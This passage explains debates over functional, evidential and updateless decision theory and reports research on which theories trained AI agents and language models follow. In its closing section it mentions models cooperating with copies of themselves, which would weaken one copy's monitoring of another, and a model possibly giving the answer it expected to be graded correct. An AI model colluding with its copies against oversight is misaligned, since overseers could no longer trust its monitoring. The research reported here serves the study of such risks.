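Demski thinks EDT also has a problem, at least for a program that can prove what it is about to do. The program would have to calculate what to expect given an act that it has proved it won't perform. That act has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Schwarz notes in his report that many theorists, from Kolmogorov onwards, have argued that conditional probabilities can be well defined even when the condition has probability zero.

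### Which processes run the same algorithm?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, an FDT agent would have to know which processes compute her function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If "–" means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign, which is a different algorithm. If "–" means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which algorithm the foreign calculator runs, and so no fact settles whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

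Several defenders replied that the two needn't be identical. Anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays. FDT requires only this of a predictor, so it doesn't matter what language she records her forecasts in.

MacAskill also worried that if the standard for matching an agent's function is loose enough, part of the US economy might happen to meet it. Supposing that the agent chose differently would then mean supposing that the economy was different too. This worry seems less serious, because we would have to know the agent's choices already to match them with the economy's states by an arbitrary scheme, so we couldn't use the scheme to work out one from the other.

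It is harder to say how alike two processes must be. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), your decision algorithm is a much smaller part of you than everything you have learned and seen, and the world contains many more instances of it. This explains how a predictor could run your algorithm without reproducing all of you. But the smaller that part is, the more choices made by strangers count as yours. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* objects that regarding yourself as an algorithm at all is a substantive claim about what you are and needs its own defence. A critic could agree about which processes match hers and still deny that she is choosing for them.

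The link between a prediction and the agent's decision procedure can be weak. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor goes only by nationality, knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes. Several commenters were happy with that choice, since an Englishman won't get the million whatever he does.

Demski was less sure. Suppose a Scot's choice stems from a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots grew up with. If he had chosen differently, those other Scots might have too, which might have changed the predictor's view of Scots. Demski thought this effect might be too small to matter. But one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 1 in 1,000, so even a small effect could determine whether an FDT agent should one-box.

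MacAskill's charge of discontinuity concerns the same grey area. FDT recommends two-boxing when a gene causes people to one-box and also leads to a full box, but it recommends one-boxing when the mechanism is a predictor who models each person's reasoning. If the first mechanism is gradually changed into the second, the recommendation reverses at some step, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

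Demski and Vaniver replied that every theory has such switches. If one hotel's price slowly rises, at some point an extra penny makes a traveller switch to another. But at that point the traveller hardly cares which hotel she gets, whereas an FDT agent, if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, goes in a single step from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000. A defender can smooth this out by saying that dependence comes in degrees, or that the agent is never sure whether it holds, but must then explain what the degrees measure or what the agent is unsure about.

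CDT's advice can also depend on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a CDT agent should two-box against a predictor who relies on statistical patterns. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating people's thoughts, and that a simulated person might be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. In that case, CDT recommends one-boxing, for the causal reason Cooper and colleagues gave.

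### Learning what the algorithm returns

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog considered the most natural way to fill the gap in FDT, which is for the agent to ask what she would expect if she learned what her algorithm returns. This requires only ordinary conditional probabilities, but it turns FDT into a version of EDT. That version is updateless because she asks the question without using her present evidence. In the gene version of Newcomb's problem, learning that her algorithm one-boxes would make her almost sure that she carries the gene, so she would one-box. FDT's inventors wanted to avoid this result.

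The agent might count only what she would learn about other algorithms, which would exclude a gene because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a smoking case in which an algorithm checks whether each person has a lesion and, if so, makes that person less healthy and more likely to smoke. The agent's choice is then evidence about another algorithm's output, so she gives up smoking even though this doesn't improve her health.

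So a defender of functional decision theory needs a link between algorithms that is more than statistical. Such a link can be proved for exact copies, because an agent who assumes that her function returns "cooperate" can deduce that her copy cooperates too. She can't deduce this about someone who merely thinks like her, and the main evidence of a link between them is that their choices tend to match.

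### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, pragmatic FDT, does without a general theory of logical counterfactuals. It comes from a defender of FDT who counts himself as, just barely, a published academic decision theorist. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is.
2. She looks for processes that probably mirror her own decision process, meaning that one turns into the other if you relabel the inputs and outputs.
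3. For each candidate, she finds the policy that would do best if the other process followed it too. She weights this by the probability that the mirroring is real, and assumes that the world otherwise behaves as CDT describes.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the CDT act. If none does, she follows CDT.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem expects the opaque box to be empty unless the predictor mirrors her. CDT recommends taking both boxes, for $1,000. If she assigns probability p to this mirroring, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, so she one-boxes once p exceeds 1 in 1,000.

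Read literally, the rule fails for an agent who would expect a full box even without mirroring. She scores two-boxing, the CDT act, at $1,001,000. One-boxing can never beat that, so she takes both boxes even if she is certain that the predictor mirrors her. Allowing for mirroring when scoring two-boxing as well fixes this. She then one-boxes if she puts the probability of mirroring above 1 in 1,000, whatever she otherwise expects to find in the box.

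Because the threshold is so low, much depends on what determines p. Under the proposal, the agent should usually take both boxes when the predictor is a perceptive human with a good gut sense of who will one-box. Yet she should one-box if she thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that this gut sense tracks her decision.

The agent can estimate p by ordinary methods, such as comparing two programs' code, searching for an input on which they differ, or testing a predictor's record in randomised trials. For example, experimenters can rewrite a program before the predictor examines it. The forecasts will change with the program if the predictor simulates it, but not if the predictor relies on who wrote it. Such tests suit software that people can copy and rerun, but they are much less useful to a person who meets a predictor once.

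They also don't resolve the main disagreement. A trial can show that forecasts depend on what the agent was like when the predictor examined her, which defenders of CDT already accept. But it can't show that she should treat the forecast as depending on what she chooses afterwards, which Pragmatic FDT simply assumes in its third step.

### Which prior?

UDT avoids many of these difficulties in simple problems. Demski represents such a problem as a tree of chance events and choices, with one player and known probabilities. A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected value from the start of the tree. Game theorists usually also require each choice to be best from the point at which the player makes it, but UDT does not.

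In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent who sees tails hands over $100 and gets nothing in return.

That answer depends on the prior, because the agent pays only if her prior gave heads a probability above 1 in 101. It is also unclear how far back the prior should go. An agent who ignores only the result of the toss can still use what she knows about coins. If she ignored everything she had learned, she would no longer know what kind of universe she was in, or have any particular reason to think that others shared her values.

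*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies a prior that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can generate. It proves that an agent with such a prior can never treat its policy and its environment as independent. But this makes the agent's choices evidence about the world, and the paper builds on a form of EDT, with FDT as an alternative.

The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) use a set of hypotheses instead of a single prior. They score each policy by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis in the set and choose the highest-scoring one. The designers pass the policy directly to the environment, so the environment can respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem. This handles a predictor who knows the agent's policy, but it doesn't explain how the predictor learned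 it.

Mathematical facts cause further trouble. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying looks as good as it does with a coin. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is odd, she can keep scoring policies the same way only if she gives weight to a case in which that digit of pi is even. To be updateless about mathematics, she needs logical counterfactuals. She also has to decide how much mathematics to set aside, because if she set it all aside, she couldn't calculate what a policy is worth.

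In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) lists this among several problems he considers mostly wide open. He invented UDT but is not sure it is even on the right track. He suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance.

Some of the puzzles involve other players. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver can show that she has committed to going straight, the other does best to swerve. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit, they crash. Agents who predict each other by reasoning can also race to commit, which gives them an incentive to stop thinking early and settle on a policy.

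Dai also describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, in which nobody can tell the two types apart. The agents are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. With Schwarz's prison terms and nine in ten agents following UDT, the UDT agents stay silent and serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years on average, while the CDT agents confess and serve 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. The UDT agents chose well by their own standard, since they would serve five years if they all confessed. But the CDT agents do better, which is awkward for anyone who recommends a theory by how well its followers do.

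Selfishness, which Dai raised in connection with Bomb, is another problem. UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so an agent has to care about her copies as she does about herself. Suppose a machine is about to copy a selfish person, and one of the two will then choose between eating one scoop of ice cream and giving the other person two scoops. Before the copying, she wants the chooser to give the ice cream away, because an even chance of two scoops is better than an even chance of one, but afterwards the chooser would rather eat the one scoop.

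One commenter suggested that a selfish person could adopt UDT once she was in such a situation, with values that count only the copies of her who are also in it. Dai replied that this would make her selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that she might want to think for much longer before agreeing to it.

### Commitments instead of rational choices

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but no longer calling them rational. He invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made it will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker out of loyalty to her earlier self, while admitting that it would be rational to keep the money. Schmied leaves the scope of the commitment to later research, which would still have to settle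 which prior to use. He treats logical counterfactuals as a separate problem. He offers commitment theory mainly as a way to make FDT's recommendations easier to accept, and thinks it ultimately fails as a theory.

Dai didn't want to give up the word "rational" yet. He said nobody had ruled out a more elegant theory, on which we should always do what is rational.

Yudkowsky replied that a CDT agent who made the commitment would not become an FDT agent. She commits because of what committing will cause, and committing today can't affect a prediction that a predictor made yesterday. She therefore has no causal reason to let her commitment cover that prediction, and she would still take both of that predictor's boxes, whereas an FDT agent would take one. Yudkowsky added that such an agent would lose every race to commit first.

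Schmied answers that nobody has ever studied a human closely enough to predict whether she would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. That is probably right, and it makes the difference unimportant for humans in practice. But the answer would not apply to a program whose earlier versions somebody had kept and tested.

Another reader pointed out that a commitment that looks good to you today can make you updateless only about what you learn from now on. If you already know that the digit of pi is odd, you gain nothing by committing to pay $100, but a fully updateless agent would pay.

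## What has the dispute changed in thinking about AI agents?

MacAskill's critique changed how people argue about FDT, but there is little sign that it changed how anyone builds AI agents. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing a decision theory into them, and researchers have begun to work out which theory, if any, the trained systems' behaviour resembles.

### Why MIRI studied decision theory

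People rarely meet anything like Newcomb's predictor, because nobody can foresee another person's choices that reliably, but an AI could meet one every day. Anyone who has a program can copy it, put the copy in a simulated situation and see what it does before dealing with the original. They may also be able to read its code. Vaniver made a similar point in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, saying that once we have AIs, we can actually put them in Newcomb-like situations.

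MIRI's researchers also wanted to understand why an algorithm would decide well in situations its designers had not foreseen. They thought that someone who couldn't define the best decision in theory was probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice. They meant their ideal procedure, which no computer could run, to be a standard for judging practical ones.

An AI might also rewrite itself. A CDT program might turn itself into a one-boxer before a predictor examined it, for the same reason that a CDT agent would sign a contract to one-box. The program would then have a decision theory that its designers hadn't chosen.

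### What should developers build?

MacAskill treated the question of how an AI should make decisions as separate from the question of which acts are rational, and he expected the answer to be as messy for AIs as for people. Simple machines support his doubts about using a general theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes a robot vacuum cleaner that can move in four directions or suck up dirt. EDT works well for this robot because moving right is evidence only about where it will be, so its designer would gain nothing from a theory of logical counterfactuals.

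Demski replied that even if no machine could always follow FDT, we can still ask which single output would be best when a given machine receives a given input. He thought MacAskill's own global CDT would favour "Left" as an algorithm's output in Bomb, since setting that output also sets what a predictor finds when she runs the algorithm.

Another commenter explained FDT from the designer's point of view. Even under CDT, you should build a one-boxer if a predictor will examine the agent. On this commenter's account, the right act under FDT is whatever the agent you should have built would do.

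MacAskill rejects that last step but can accept everything before it. A developer can therefore often decide what to build without deciding which acts are rational. As with Schmied's great commitment, the theories still disagree if the predictor made her forecast before the developer started work.

Dai's worry about selfishness doesn't count against UDT here, since he saw no reason to build a selfish AI.

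The note's influence is easiest to see in later writing about FDT. Demski dropped his argument from physics in the discussion below the note, a 2021 LessWrong post was written to refute the note, and the 2026 posts on commitment theory and pragmatic FDT both link to it.

MIRI changed course for a different reason. In 2024 it shifted its effort towards policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team, which had continued this kind of research, left that June. MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

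Developers might also leave decision theory for aligned AIs to work on later. *Clarifying "wisdom"*, a June 2025 post that links to MacAskill's note, discusses foundational topics that such AIs should work on before irreversible decisions. Leaving decision theory to them would be risky if ordinary training had already given them a strong leaning towards one theory.

### What do selection and training favour?

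Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates FDT agents competing directly with agents that follow other theories. He argues that FDT does well in classical game-theory problems as well as in the cases its inventors chose. He assumes that a good decision procedure is deterministic, so that two agents who run it on the same problem reach the same decision, even if that decision is to toss a coin. He also assumes that we should adopt whichever theory earns the most utility, a standard MacAskill would want him to define more carefully.

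The outcome of any such contest depends heavily on what the agents know about one another. In Dai's mixed population, where nine in ten agents follow UDT, the CDT agents do better because nobody can tell the types apart. If UDT agents could recognise one another and confessed when paired with anyone else, they would serve an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 years, while the CDT agents would serve five. Selection would favour CDT in the first population and UDT in the second, so a simulation can't show which theory would spread among real AIs unless it accurately models how well they can tell which theory other agents follow.

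Developers usually shape an AI by scoring what it does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considered an agent that aims only to get the highest score from an overseer. The agent uses its own decision theory to seek a high score, and the overseer uses hers to calculate the expected value of the agent's act. Both theories can affect what the agent does, and Oesterheld worked out which one describes its behaviour in which situations. His paper appeared seven months before MacAskill's note.

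In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the overseer doesn't look in the opaque box and scores acts by EDT. She gives 990,000 points for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The agent's act causes its score, so even a CDT agent one-boxes. If she scores acts by CDT, with a fixed view of how likely the box is to be full, two-boxing earns 1,000 points more, so even an EDT agent two-boxes. But if she counts the money the agent brings back, her own decision theory doesn't affect the score, so a CDT agent two-boxes and an EDT agent one-boxes.

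Many learning systems don't reason about what to do. In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent estimates each act's reward, mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate, and revises its estimates as rewards come in. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens when rewards also depend directly on the agent's policy. In their practical example, if other drivers learn that a type of self-driving car always gives way, they cut in more often, and driving cautiously becomes less rewarding for the car.

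"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based reinforcement learning agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it selects has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the agent's reward estimates become accurate and that it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate.

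In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with the same probability. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 if she forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. On average, one-boxing therefore yields 10p and two-boxing yields 10p + 5.

| Chance that the agent one-boxes | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing | Agent's average reward |
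|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever the agent's policy, two-boxing looks like it gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so the agent learns to two-box more often, and the predictor then fills the box less often. The agent can settle only on two-boxing every time, for a reward of 5, although it would get 10 if it always one-boxed. An agent that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could keep one-boxing, because it would never find out that two-boxing gave a higher reward.

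Reinforcement learning can look like CDT or EDT, depending on whether the predictor tracks the agent's policy or its particular act. If the predictor foresees each individual act with fixed accuracy, the agent gets more money when it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box, as EDT recommends.

The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* avoid the trap by scoring whole policies. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal when α = 0.55, and in tests averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agents one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. They also found the best policy in a version of Death in Damascus where an agent does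 best by choosing its city at random.

But the designers gave the agents the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so the agents had nothing to learn. An EDT agent with the same information would also have switched at 0.55. Preparing for the worst case also hurt the agents' performance in a separate gambling task where only 1% of worlds contained a trap. The infra-Bayesian agents typically fell 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

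### What do language models answer, prefer and do?

Developers have a practical reason to care which theory a language model follows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 points out that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating. That could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another, but easier for other agents to cooperate with these models. A developer who thought FDT was correct might still prefer a monitor that followed CDT.

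A model may know what a theory recommends without preferring it, or prefer it without acting on it. The main test of knowledge and preference is DTBench, which grew out of a dataset Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. One question with a correct answer asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. One attitude question asks what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy.

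The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models. Both understanding and agreement with EDT rose when a model spent more computation on its answers. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the attitude questions, so apparent agreement with EDT could be agreement with FDT.

Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in ten of those.

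Those ten answers suggest a preference for FDT, but the evidence is thin. No expert checked whether the model was right about what FDT recommends. In one transcript, about a blackmail case like the one with the termites, the model identified the problem as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer they considered correct. It may have been giving the answer it expected to be marked correct.

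Other tests had similar results. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 post, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 trials. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the lesion case. That combination fits FDT but not CDT or EDT.

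The models' answers therefore favour FDT, which very few academic decision theorists accept. These answers are weak evidence for the theory, because the models were trained on human writing, including many LessWrong arguments for it.

Some of the attitude questions also measure more than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, discusses a question in which an assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than EDT. The model answered no all four times it was asked whether the assistant must warn the user. That counts as a CDT answer, but a model that favoured EDT could also answer no, on the grounds that the assistant has no duty to warn her.

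There is less evidence about how models act. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, found that every model it tested endorsed one-boxing. Its pilot results suggested that fewer models would cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, although the two problems have much the same structure. The post also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determine its choice.

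*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models can cooperate more when they receive signals that another agent is similar to them. One of its measures of similarity is how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, which would be about 34% of the time if both answered at random. This cooperation doesn't reveal a model's decision theory. A model might cooperate because its choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do, or because it cares more about agents like itself.

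An experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows most directly that training can change a model's preference. The researchers trained the model on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

For each version, the model produced 16 answers at a time. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer averages (8 × 2)/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though a model that always cooperates with its copy gets 1 point a game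 and one that always defects gets nothing. Bell and colleagues described this problem.

After training in which it learned to defect in a game, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way.

The new opinion depended on how the researchers asked. Kimi never described cooperating with a twin as irrational before training, but did so in 18 of 20 trials afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no every time, before and after training. The researchers had also designed the training to produce the effect with as few resources as possible. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly, and they don't know how large the effect would be in more ordinary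 training with several agents.
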